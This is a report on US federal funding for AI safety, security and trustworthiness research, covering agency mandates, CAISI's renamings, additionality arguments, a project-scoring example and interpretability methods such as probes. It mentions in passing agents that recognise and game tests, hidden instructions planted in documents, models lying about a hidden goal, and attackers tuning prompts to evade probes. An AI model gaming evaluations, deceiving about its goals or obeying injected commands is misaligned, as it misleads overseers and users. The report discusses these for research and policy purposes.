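# Federal research on the foundations of AI safety, security and trustworthiness in the United States

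## Who funds this research, and under what mandate

The United States government pays for research on the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence (AI) through several agencies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports university scientists, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs programmes with a national security purpose, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops ways to measure and test AI systems. White House offices set priorities, and Congress provides the money. In June 2026 DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, a joint programme for university-led research on how AI models work, how to make them do what people intend and how to protect them from attack. The programme grew out of a few lines in a July 2025 White House plan.

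### Two kinds of work

Suppose an intelligence agency wants a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) to draft summaries of foreign news and field reports. The model sometimes adds a fact that appears in none of the sources.

Foundational research seeks general knowledge of how AI systems behave, fail or can be measured, and is not tied to the approval of one system. To learn why a model invents facts, researchers would ask whether training rewards a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. They would also ask whether something inside the model differs when it invents a fact, and whether a detector could pick that up. A good answer would help a hospital or a tax office as much as an intelligence agency.

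Another group would measure how often the model makes such errors in this office. Analysts would check the model's summaries of a few hundred old reports against the originals, sentence by sentence, and count the errors. The results would inform a decision on whether the office may use the tool. This is operational testing, which means testing a particular AI system under conditions close to its real use to inform a decision about releasing, buying or deploying it.

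The office needs both its own tests and general research into how these models behave. If the analysts check 300 drafts and find no invented facts, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. (The usual rule of thumb, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of cases.) An office that produces 1,000 summaries a month would have to allow for up to ten that contain invented facts. Even that estimate holds only while new reports resemble the old ones and the supplier doesn't change the model. Checking more drafts in the same office won't show whether a new crisis, another language or a software update would change the result, because that depends on how such models behave in general. But a theory of invented facts that nobody has tested on real intelligence reports may be true of laboratory models and still be no use to the analysts.

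Foundational research and testing overlap in one area. Before anyone can test a system for invented facts, someone has to work out what counts as one and how to draw a fair sample. Research on those questions produces general knowledge, so it is foundational, even though testers are its main users.

### Safety, security and trustworthiness

Safety covers harm that a system causes in use, whether or not anyone intended it. If a model invents a troop movement and a commander acts on it, that is a safety failure. Security covers deliberate attempts to attack or exploit the system. For example, a foreign intelligence service might hide an instruction in a news article so that a model leaves something out of its summary. Trustworthiness is the broader term for all the properties that justify relying on a system, including reliability, safety, security and explainability.

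The standard federal list of those properties comes from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. It has seven entries, which look like this when applied to the summarising model:

| Characteristic in the NIST framework | Question for the office |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Do the summaries match the reports, month after month? |
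| Safe | Could an error endanger life, health, property or the environment? |
| Secure and resilient | Does the tool withstand attacks, and recover from failures? |
| Accountable and transparent | Can the office learn how the supplier built the model, and who answers for mistakes? |
| Explainable and interpretable | Can an analyst find out how the model arrived at a sentence and what to make of it? |
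| Privacy-enhanced | Does the tool protect personal details in the reports? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Does it handle reports about some groups of people worse than others? |

NIST treated validity and reliability as the base for the other properties of trustworthy AI. It also warned that these properties can conflict. For example, an office that logs everything for accountability holds more private data.

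The framework is due for revision. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of about a hundred recommended steps for federal agencies (archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan includes a request that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. The request doesn't mention any of the seven characteristics, though the entry on bias is closest to the language it targets. In a March 2026 briefing for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as upcoming work.

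### The agencies

Two offices that report to the president set the direction for this research. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises on science and coordinates the agencies' work, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) assembles the president's budget request to Congress. OSTP also helps OMB review research budgets, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress on federal computing research.

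NSF funds university research outside medicine. It has supported AI research since the early 1960s and now invests over $700 million a year in it, according to its page *Super Intelligence*. DARPA funds high-risk research for national security, in programmes with a fixed end date. It belongs to the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The intelligence agencies have their own research funder, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), under the Director of National Intelligence.

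The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories and their supercomputers. Its main AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). The mission is mostly research done with AI rather than research on whether AI is safe, so it would be a mistake to count its budget as AI safety funding.

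NIST, in the Department of Commerce, is the government's agency for measurement and standards. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and writes guidelines for other testers. CAISI has assessed particular Chinese models and has also published general research on how AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on tests to score higher.

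The president asked Congress for $2.8 billion in fiscal 2026 to fund AI research and development across the agencies that coordinate their computing research. It is hard to tell how much of that would go to safety, because the National Science and Technology Council reports AI spending as a single subject area. The total probably excludes IARPA's work, since IARPA takes part in the coordination but is not listed among the agencies that report AI research.

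### How the mandate came about

Congress gave this research a legal basis in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a coordinating office in the White House. The executive branch sets the detailed priorities, and a new president can replace them.

The Biden administration set out its priorities in May 2023 in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*. The plan, which AGORA archives, succeeds those of 2016 and 2019 and contains nine strategies. Strategy 4 concerns the safety and security of AI systems, including research on how to test and verify what they do. Strategy 6 concerns measurement through standards and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Under Strategy 1, on fundamental research, the council conceded that the field had no unified theory of what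 AI systems can and cannot do. It also noted that generative models "hallucinate", as in the summarising example, and called for research to reduce such fabrications, explain what models produce and make the models more resilient to attack.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The White House released the Action Plan in response to Trump's order, according to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026). The strategic plan of May 2023 predated Biden's order and did not depend on it, but the new administration soon began to replace the plan too.

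The Action Plan's passage on safety research is short. It begins from the premise that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", frontier systems being the most capable ones of their day. Engineers know in outline how a language model works, but they often cannot explain why it produced a particular output. That makes its behaviour hard to predict, and a model whose behaviour is hard to predict is hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. In the plan as AGORA reproduces it, the White House recommends research in three fields:

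- interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour, from its internal workings or from its observed conduct;
- AI control, which in the federal documents means techniques for building AI systems that reliably carry out human intent;
- adversarial robustness, a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately attacks it.

Under the White House plan, DARPA was to lead a "technology development program" in these fields with CAISI and NSF, and AI Forge is the result. The White House also wanted the next national strategic plan to prioritize fundamental advances in the same fields, and it proposed a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses. In a separate passage on evaluations, it asked NIST, the Department of Energy, NSF and other science agencies to develop the science of measuring AI models, and asked NIST to publish guidelines so that agencies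 can evaluate systems for their own missions. The White House plan thus keeps something like the distinction between research and testing, although it does not use those terms.

Since 2023, the reason for studying these subjects has changed much more than the subjects themselves. The Biden plan starts from the need to manage AI's risks to people and their rights, while the Action Plan starts from the wish to use AI fully in national security, which poor understanding of the models hinders. A researcher could send much the same proposal to either administration, but reviewers would have to judge the results by a somewhat different standard, because under the newer reasoning an explanation that never helps anyone field a system is probably of little use. There is also some tension within the Action Plan, which calls for "fundamental breakthroughs" but assigns them to a technology development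 programme.

Two months later the three fields reappeared in budget guidance. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that OMB director Russell Vought and OSTP director Michael Kratsios had sent agency heads a memo on research priorities for fiscal 2027, the current budget year, which began on 1 October 2026. The memo for fiscal 2028 is already out. For fundamental AI research, the White House told agencies in the 2027 memo to emphasise "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", along with adversarial robustness, resilience and security. It also asked for better ways to evaluate and measure properties of AI such as reliability, accuracy and robustness. The memo has some influence because agencies consult it when they draw up their budget requests, but it provides no money and Congress need not follow it.

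The same memo requires agencies to report their spending as basic research, applied research or experimental development. Basic research is done to gain new knowledge for its own sake, applied research is done to gain it for a practical aim, and experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. These categories do not match the distinction between foundational research and operational testing. A study of why models invent facts could count as basic or applied. The office's check of its own summarising tool would often count as neither, because it is done to inform a decision and adds little to general knowledge.

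### The strategic plan that has not appeared

The successor to the 2023 plan seems not to exist yet. It was to guide federal AI research for three to five years. The government asked the public for ideas between 29 April and 29 May 2025 and received 333 usable responses. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, posted them as *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. The White House list of OSTP releases from May to October 2026 includes a report on renewing American science and several international agreements, but no AI research plan. No announcement of the plan had turned up by early December 2026.

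For now, agencies work from a mix of old and new policy. The AI chapter of the National Science and Technology Council's May 2026 supplement cites the Action Plan as its policy, but its headings closely follow the 2023 plan: next-generation research, human-AI collaboration, datasets, standards and partnerships. It no longer has a heading for the old strategy on ethical, legal and societal implications. The "safety and security" strategy has become "security and resilience", which now covers interpretability and controllability. Searching federal research documents for "safety" alone will therefore miss much of the relevant work.

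In August 2026 the White House released a broader document, the *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). Its appendix names twelve subfields of AI and autonomy as critical, including interpretability and control, and adversarial robustness and AI security, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026). OSTP and the National Security Council are to follow it with more detailed strategies for each technology. The August strategy confirms the three fields as priorities but does not specify how to divide effort among them or what would count as progress, which the missing plan was supposed to do.

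It is also partly unclear how far agencies have carried out the Action Plan as a whole. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counted 103 recommendations in the plan. As of 27 August 2026, it found a completed public output for seven, partial implementation for 54 and work in progress on nine. It could not verify anything about the other 33 from public sources.

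### CAISI's three names

The Biden administration founded CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to advance the science of AI safety and test advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and moved the emphasis to national security and competitiveness. Since autumn 2026 its official name, as given on its NIST page, has been the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The reports linked from that page still use CAISI, which remains the name most people will encounter.

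CAISI now defines risk more narrowly. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems for vulnerabilities and hidden malicious behaviour, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. Its mission does not include making research grants, so it contributes testing expertise to AI Forge more than funding for universities.

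The centre has little basis in law, so the executive branch can rename it or change its purpose again until Congress passes legislation to formalise it. At a House hearing in January 2026, the co-leader of the chamber's earlier AI task force said the forthcoming Great American AI Act would do this, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*.

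### Reading pages that say "super intelligence"

The third name comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until someone amends them, and that the order does not change which technology federal law covers.

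The order uses "superintelligence" (SI) for anything that already met the legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. In the technology industry, the word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. "SI research" on an NSF page therefore means ordinary AI research, and the term does not indicate how powerful the systems are.

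The definition may change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal one, but only Congress can put it into law. In early December, Giella (2026) wrote in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects Congress to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Giella also found the old and new terms side by side on State Department and Energy Department pages. On NSF's page, the link labelled "Find funding in SI" runs a search for "artificial intelligence". Anyone looking for a funding call or an old report should search for both terms.

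## Deciding what government should fund

The companies that build frontier models already study how to make them safe, and some have far more money than any federal research office. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). NSF invests about half of one percent of that amount in AI research each year. A federal programme can't outspend such companies, so its designer first has to work out which useful research they will leave undone.

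### Additionality and public goods

Additionality is the difference public money makes compared with what would have happened without it. Even an excellent project can have no additionality. Suppose NSF pays a university to build a tool that detects when an AI model invents facts, and a company releases an equally good one in the same month. Taxpayers have paid for something they would have had anyway. But if the company would have taken three more years, the grant has made the tool available three years sooner, and if the company would have kept its tool private, the grant has produced a published method that others can use. So it helps to ask whether the work would have happened without the grant, when it would have happened, and who could have used it.

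Companies leave some valuable research undone because its results are a public good, meaning that one person can use them without leaving less for others and that it is hard to keep them from people who haven't paid. Published knowledge of why models produce false statements has both features. Suppose a study costs $5 million, and its results are worth $2 million to the company that pays for it and $1 million to each of 20 hospitals, agencies and rival firms. The study is worth $22 million in all, but the company would lose $3 million by doing it, so the standard economic argument is that government should fund it with a grant.

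The case for government funding depends heavily on how much the company itself would gain. If the results were worth $6 million to the company, it would do the study without help, even though most of the benefit would go to others. Showing that research would benefit many people therefore doesn't show that the government needs to pay for it. Funding also has to produce research that wouldn't otherwise happen. Few people can do research on frontier models, and a grant that moves them from one good safety project to another adds little unless it also trains new researchers.

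### The argument that companies will underinvest

The criteria in CNAS's *Securing America’s AI Future* (2025) apply this reasoning to federal AI research. Experts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote them in June 2025 in answer to the White House's request for ideas for a new strategic plan. American firms had invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, but CNAS expected some kinds of research to stay short of money if commercial incentives alone guided it. It asked the government to put first any research that would:

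- inform the making of US policy;
- strengthen the carrying out of that policy;
- lack a commercial incentive, either to do the work or to publish it;
- support foundational AI research.

Only the third criterion tests additionality directly. Its second half matters because a company may want to know how often its model fails but have no reason to tell anyone. The first two criteria cover cases where the government itself will use the knowledge, for example to decide which models are safe to use on classified networks. The fourth is the weakest guide, because companies do foundational research too. A project on the inner workings of language models could easily meet it and still duplicate work at three laboratories.

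CNAS's more specific reason for public work on benchmarks was that the government can offer neutrality, continuity and access to classified information. A company can't easily be neutral when its own product is among those tested, and most university groups lack access to classified information.

DARPA makes a narrower argument in *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for university applicants. Military and intelligence systems may have to act where lives are at stake, faster than a human can supervise, on old computer networks and under strict certification rules, a combination that commercial products seldom face. DARPA says the resulting research problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", so private industry gives them too little money and attention, but it provides no figures on what companies spend. It also hopes to make the problems less risky until frontier companies choose to invest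 in them, so it expects a commercial payoff eventually and is really arguing about who should pay for the early stage.

DARPA drew its list of problems from a January 2026 workshop that eight frontier AI companies attended. Their participation can help DARPA avoid funding work they would do anyway, since they know their own plans. But they also benefit if taxpayers fund research they would otherwise have to pay for. A company research plan that omits a problem is therefore stronger evidence that the problem deserves public money than the companies' agreement that it does.

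### What the companies already do

Some research on interpretability and alignment (getting models to follow human intentions) does have a commercial payoff. Fortune described Anthropic's research in these fields under the heading "Safety leads to sales". Business customers also want a model that follows instructions, doesn't invent facts and resists commands hidden in a document, so a company that can explain and prevent failures of these kinds has a better product.

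It is harder to tell how much the companies spend. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways for the public to follow the company's work, including how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one company for one week, and the company decides what counts as safety work. Safety staffing also seems small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

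For additionality, the absolute amount of safety research companies do and the questions they choose matter more than the small percentages critics usually cite to show that companies neglect safety. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, so 6% of its research computing is probably more than most university groups could get. A federal programme that repeated the same experiments on smaller models would add almost nothing, even if the company's percentage were very low.

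For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators and found large gaps in what the companies do and disclose. The institute campaigns for stronger limits on AI, and the grades are based mostly on public documents. On information sharing, three companies earned a B+ or B- and the other six a D+ or lower. The weakest category was existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Two companies got a D+, one a D and six an F. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report did credit companies with interpretability research and with monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. At least some companies are therefore doing safety research, but the index gives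 little reason to think that it covers the most serious risks or that all the results are public.

DARPA's claim is more convincing for some of its problems than for others. It wants methods that trace a failure back through a long series of steps without looking inside the model. The company that built the model can look inside, so it needs such methods less than a customer or an accident investigator does. DARPA also wants common measures of resistance to attack that certifying officials can trust, and a company gains little by paying for a measure that may favour its rivals. Both the methods and the measures look like good uses of public money.

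Other entries on the list are much closer to the market. One is research on models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high, which banks and hospitals would pay for. Another is how to check the work of AI systems that make scientific discoveries, and companies that sell such systems already have reason to show that the discoveries are real. These topics may still include work that industry would neglect, but applicants should have to identify it.

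The comparison supports CNAS's criteria somewhat more than DARPA's claim, because the criteria allow for research that companies do but keep private. With either one, the government still needs to check each project against companies' current work.

### The fiscal 2028 memo

The White House adopted much of this reasoning in its latest guidance on research budgets, a memo on fiscal 2028 priorities that the heads of OSTP and OMB sent to agencies on 21 July 2026 (Kratsios and Vought, 2026, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*). Kratsios and Vought write that the federal government has an advantage over industry in work "where payoffs are long-horizon, broadly distributed, and difficult to realize privately". They tell agencies to raise the share of foundational research in their budgets. The term covers basic and use-inspired research in any science, from plasma physics to cell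 biology, and does not refer specifically to AI safety.

The memo also includes a test of additionality. An agency that wants to expand later-stage development significantly should justify why the work "would not occur absent Federal support". Foundational research faces no such test, presumably because Kratsios and Vought assume that industry won't do enough of it. That assumption is shaky for AI, partly because, as they observe, industry now drives a growing share even of basic research. Elsewhere, however, they ask agencies to favour work that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own, given the scale of private investment in AI.

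AI enters the memo mainly as an instrument for other sciences. Agencies are to treat support for the Genesis Mission as "a central R&D priority". The mission's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, and Kratsios and Vought ask for four kinds of investment in it or alongside it:

- research that uses AI to make discoveries which older methods could not;
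- large models trained on scientific data, for instance to simulate materials or fusion;
- the datasets that such models need;
- automated laboratories in which AI systems propose hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results.

The mission had already made its first research awards by then, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in the same news digest as the memo.

The new 14-page memo does not cover AI safety. The terms interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness do not appear in it, and it does not mention AI Forge. The previous year's memo, White House (2025), covered all three subjects. The closest topics in the new memo are uncertainty quantification (working out how far to trust a calculation), the verification of simulations, cryptography, and robots that operate reliably in the real world. The "mathematics of optimization and control" also appears,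 but that is an old branch of engineering mathematics for keeping systems such as aircraft stable.

Agencies can still fund this research despite the omission. Kratsios and Vought ask them to favour computer science in general, and list AI among the technologies that depend on foundational research. The White House also treats its August strategy, the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), as a companion to the memo. The strategy lists the three AI Forge fields as critical and says that agencies should complement private investment and carry more of the cost of security needs that private investors have less reason to meet. A programme manager who wants money for safety research can therefore cite the strategy to support the choice of subject and the memo to justify funding it. Still, a field is easier to cut if budget guidance names it one year and not the next.

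The Genesis Mission also offers an opening for safety research. If an AI system runs a chemistry laboratory without a person approving each step, someone has to check its conclusions and limit what it can do. The AI Forge guide covers both problems and also considers an "AI scientist" that goes rogue. The memo provides for the automated laboratory but mentions neither safeguard. An agency could reasonably propose treating research on these safeguards as part of building the laboratory.

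Kratsios and Vought also instruct agencies to keep "gap maps", which compare what an agency funds with the unsolved problems in its field and show where work is missing or duplicated. Such a map would be valuable for AI safety only if companies disclosed enough of their unpublished research to make it accurate. They also want more projects in which industry or charities share the cost. This can conflict with additionality, because a company that offers to pay half values the work and might have paid for all of it. Research with no private backer may need public funding most.

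### National security and the wider public

AI Forge chooses its problems by their value to national security. The case for doing so is strong where the government is the only customer, as it is for AI agents that work across several levels of secrecy without leaking information between them. People of different politics also accept national security as a reason for safety research. Nonnecke, in *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*, described the opacity of AI models as "a serious national security risk", though she writes for Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose concerns are much wider than defence.

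But some neglected research has no military sponsor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that there is no standardized data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy and explainability, and that frontier model developers rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. It also cited research in which improving privacy reduced fairness and improving safety reduced accuracy, with no agreed framework for handling the trade-offs. These subjects have at least as good a claim to federal funding as DARPA's under the test of additionality, because companies often neither measure these properties nor publish the results.

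Defenders of the security approach can reply that its results will be useful elsewhere. A method that finds the cause of a model's error in an intelligence report should also work on a medical record. This is true of much basic work on interpretability, and it is a good argument against judging a project by its sponsor. But a programme built around military missions has little reason to study whether a benefits office's model treats some applicants worse than others, and work on drones won't answer that question. Secrecy may also stop the results from spreading. National security therefore seems a sound basis for one programme but a poor one for the whole federal portfolio, especially since Kratsios and Vought themselves justify public research by its widely shared benefits.

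### Present failures and future systems

CNAS wants part of the money to go to research that assumes AI will keep improving quickly, though it concedes that this may not happen. It argues that such research is most valuable if AI transforms the economy and national security, so it can be worth funding even if that outcome is uncertain. For example, a method that would save $100 billion in a scenario with a 10% chance of occurring is worth $10 billion on average, before allowing for the chance that the method fails. The White House takes the possibility of rapid progress seriously enough to name artificial general intelligence in its August strategy as a source of "fundamentally new opportunities and threats".

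Nobody can test a method on a system that doesn't exist yet. Researchers who study current failures find out within months whether an idea works, while those who study future systems have to use stand-ins and may spend years on a danger that takes a different form when it arrives. Today's models are also already harming people.

Through AI Forge, DARPA asks for both evidence that current models stay within limits and groundwork that would let people keep control of more capable ones. Some problems affect both current and future systems. The guide warns, for example, that capable agents can learn to recognise a test and game it, which spoils evaluations today and would be far more dangerous in a system able to do serious harm. A programme that can find such problems to work on gets early feedback without giving up its longer-term aim. The company grades show that existential safety is neglected,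 which is a reason to fund some purely forward-looking work as well. But if progress is as fast as supporters of such work expect, a ten-year project on future systems may finish too late to matter, so even this work needs to produce usable results along the way.

### Whether safety research speeds up AI

A different objection is that safety research makes AI more capable and so brings the dangers closer. An agent that reliably does what its user wants is safer but also more useful, so companies will sell it sooner and give it more to do. Interpretability research could also show engineers how to train a stronger model.

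*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which an AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and its customers, while a regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe without delaying progress or depriving customers too much. In the baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research works, which nobody has measured. The model's result about timing is more useful here. Among the simple rules Gan tested, committing to safety research before knowing how well it will work has little downside "unless safety work also advances capability".

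Many officials would not object to safety research that also makes models more useful, since the AI Action Plan calls for such research partly so that the government can use AI more. Even those who worry about the speed of AI development can point out that companies spend so much on capabilities that a university grant would hardly change the pace. This is probably right for most grants, but if the companies would soon have found the same technique, the grant does as little to make AI safer as it does to speed it up.

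The objection that safety research also advances capabilities applies most strongly to projects that government already has less reason to fund because companies would probably do them anyway. Companies most want techniques that make a model more obedient and more competent, and they will usually develop these without government help. A method for investigating failures from the outside, or a fair test of security, adds less to what a model can do and is less likely to find a private sponsor.

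### Scoring three projects

Suppose a programme manager can afford one of three projects, each based on a problem in the AI Forge guide. The first would train models to recognise when a task is beyond their abilities and ask for help. The second would trace an agent's failure to its cause without access to the model's internals. The third would build an automated attacker that probes military AI systems, learns from each attempt and tries again. The manager scores each project from 1 to 5 on four criteria. A 5 is always best for the funder, so it means quick results on one criterion and a low risk of misuse on another. The scores are illustrative.

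| Project | Additionality | Breadth of benefit | Time to payoff | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for help | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Tracing failures | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Automated attacker | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Research on getting AI systems to ask for help would benefit nearly every user, but companies already have reason to work on it. Research on tracing failures would take longest, and its results would be of little use to a criminal. The attack tool depends on knowledge of military systems that companies mostly lack. Testers could use the tool soon, but so could an enemy who stole it.

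The manager then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Each project comes first under one of these three sets of weights:

| Weights for additionality, breadth, time and misuse | Asking for help | Tracing failures | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 3.5 | **3.75** | 3.25 |
| Urgent military need: 40%, 10%, 40%, 10% | 2.9 | 3.3 | **4.0** |
| Wide public benefit: 10%, 50%, 30%, 10% | **4.0** | 3.5 | 2.9 |

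A manager who chose the weights after seeing the scores could justify any of the three, which is a good reason to publish the weights before applications arrive.

Adding up the scores is also flawed because it lets a broad benefit make up for low additionality, although a grant achieves nothing if the work would happen anyway. It makes more sense to multiply. Suppose the additionality scores of 2, 4 and 5 mean a 25%, 75% and 100% chance that the work would not happen without the grant. The manager averages the other three scores, keeping the public-benefit weights in proportion, and multiplies the result by that chance. Asking for help then falls from first place to last, with 1.1 points against 2.6 for tracing failures and 2.7 for the attacker. The top two are so close that the attacker's risk of misuse should probably decide between them, and a manager with no secure place to keep the attacker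 should rule it out.

The result is sensitive to a guess about whether companies would do the work on getting models to ask for help. If there were a 75% chance that they would not, that project would score 3.2 and come first again. Before spending anything, the manager can investigate this by asking the companies what they are working on and what they intend to publish. The applicants could also change the project to test whether models from several companies ask for help when a commander's orders change, instead of training another model to do so. No single company is well placed to run that test.

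## Funding research on how models work inside

The project on tracing failures in the scoring example assumed no access to a model's internals. Researchers who have that access use it to try to explain the model's behaviour. Both kinds of work count as interpretability, and both usually produce either a detector, which warns that a model is doing something wrong, or an explanation, which identifies what made the model do it. An explanation needs much stronger evidence, so a funder should find out early which one a proposal offers.

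### Correlation and cause

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call a pattern in the activations a feature when it tends to appear with something recognisable, such as French text or a question about someone's age.

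Suppose the intelligence office's summarising model sometimes invents a casualty figure, and researchers find two features that are active almost every time it does. Feature A is active when the source is a translation, and feature B when the text leads a reader to expect a number. Translated reports in this office often leave out casualty figures, so the two features tend to appear together. Both correlate with the error, and either could be used to flag it.

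To find the cause, the researchers have to intervene. They run the model again on the same report, change one feature by hand and let the rest of the computation proceed as usual. Say the model writes an invented figure whenever the score 4B + 0.5A − 2 is above zero:

| Run | A | B | Score | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | Invents a figure |
| A switched off | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | Invents a figure |
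| B switched off | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | Leaves the figure out |

Feature B causes the error, and feature A mostly accompanies it. An office that relied on the correlation might stop giving the model translated reports, but the errors would continue on any other report that lacked a figure.

Nobody has such a formula for a real model, so researchers count results over many reports. If switching off B reduces the number of reports with invented figures from 90 in 100 to 20, and switching off a randomly chosen feature of similar size leaves it at 88, B probably matters. Such tests can still miss a feature that matters, because another part of the model may take over when it is switched off. Switching a feature off may also put the model in a state that it never reaches in normal use, so any effect may be weak evidence about ordinary behaviour.

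### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They collect texts with known labels, such as honest and dishonest answers, record the activations for each and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. This takes very little computation, because the model has already produced the activations.

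*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Google DeepMind of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a full language model that judged the same requests, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe handled the clear cases and the language model handled the uncertain 8%, the error rate was lower than with either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

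The same researchers found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, partly because the probes averaged scores across tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score +10, and the harmless tokens around it each score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5, and the probe flags the request. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is about −0.9, and the probe misses it. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. But their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adjusting their prompts until one worked.

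Harmful requests can be detected from their text, but a lie is harder to detect when nothing in the text gives it away. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI tried to detect such lies. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false, usually because it contradicted something earlier in the conversation. They then took two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and the other as a lie, and removed the written reasoning so that the texts had the same structure.

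The best probe gave a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer 99.5% of the time. With a fixed alarm threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

These results are strong, but they would not be enough to accuse a model of lying in ordinary use. If the same error rates held for 100,000 answers, 100 of them lies, the probe would catch 94 lies and raise about 3,000 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. An office with enough staff to check about 3,000 answers could use the probe to choose which ones to check.

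It is also unclear how far the result will carry over to other settings. The researchers report that the training conversations were mostly artificial and that only 5.5% included written reasoning. Their definition leaves out statements that are true but misleading. An earlier team that used a smaller dataset and a simpler probe had reached the opposite result in the same setting, finding probes ineffective at detecting hidden goals. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) confirmed in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* that simple probes can fail on text unlike their training data. They prompted a model to play contrasting characters and used its activations to find directions associated with deception and flattery. Probes that used only those directions did better across ten test datasets than probes trained on the raw activations.

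An agency that funds a probe should have someone other than the probe's developers collect the test data, preferably from real use. A probe shows only correlation, so even one that detected lies perfectly wouldn't show why the model lied or how to stop it.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

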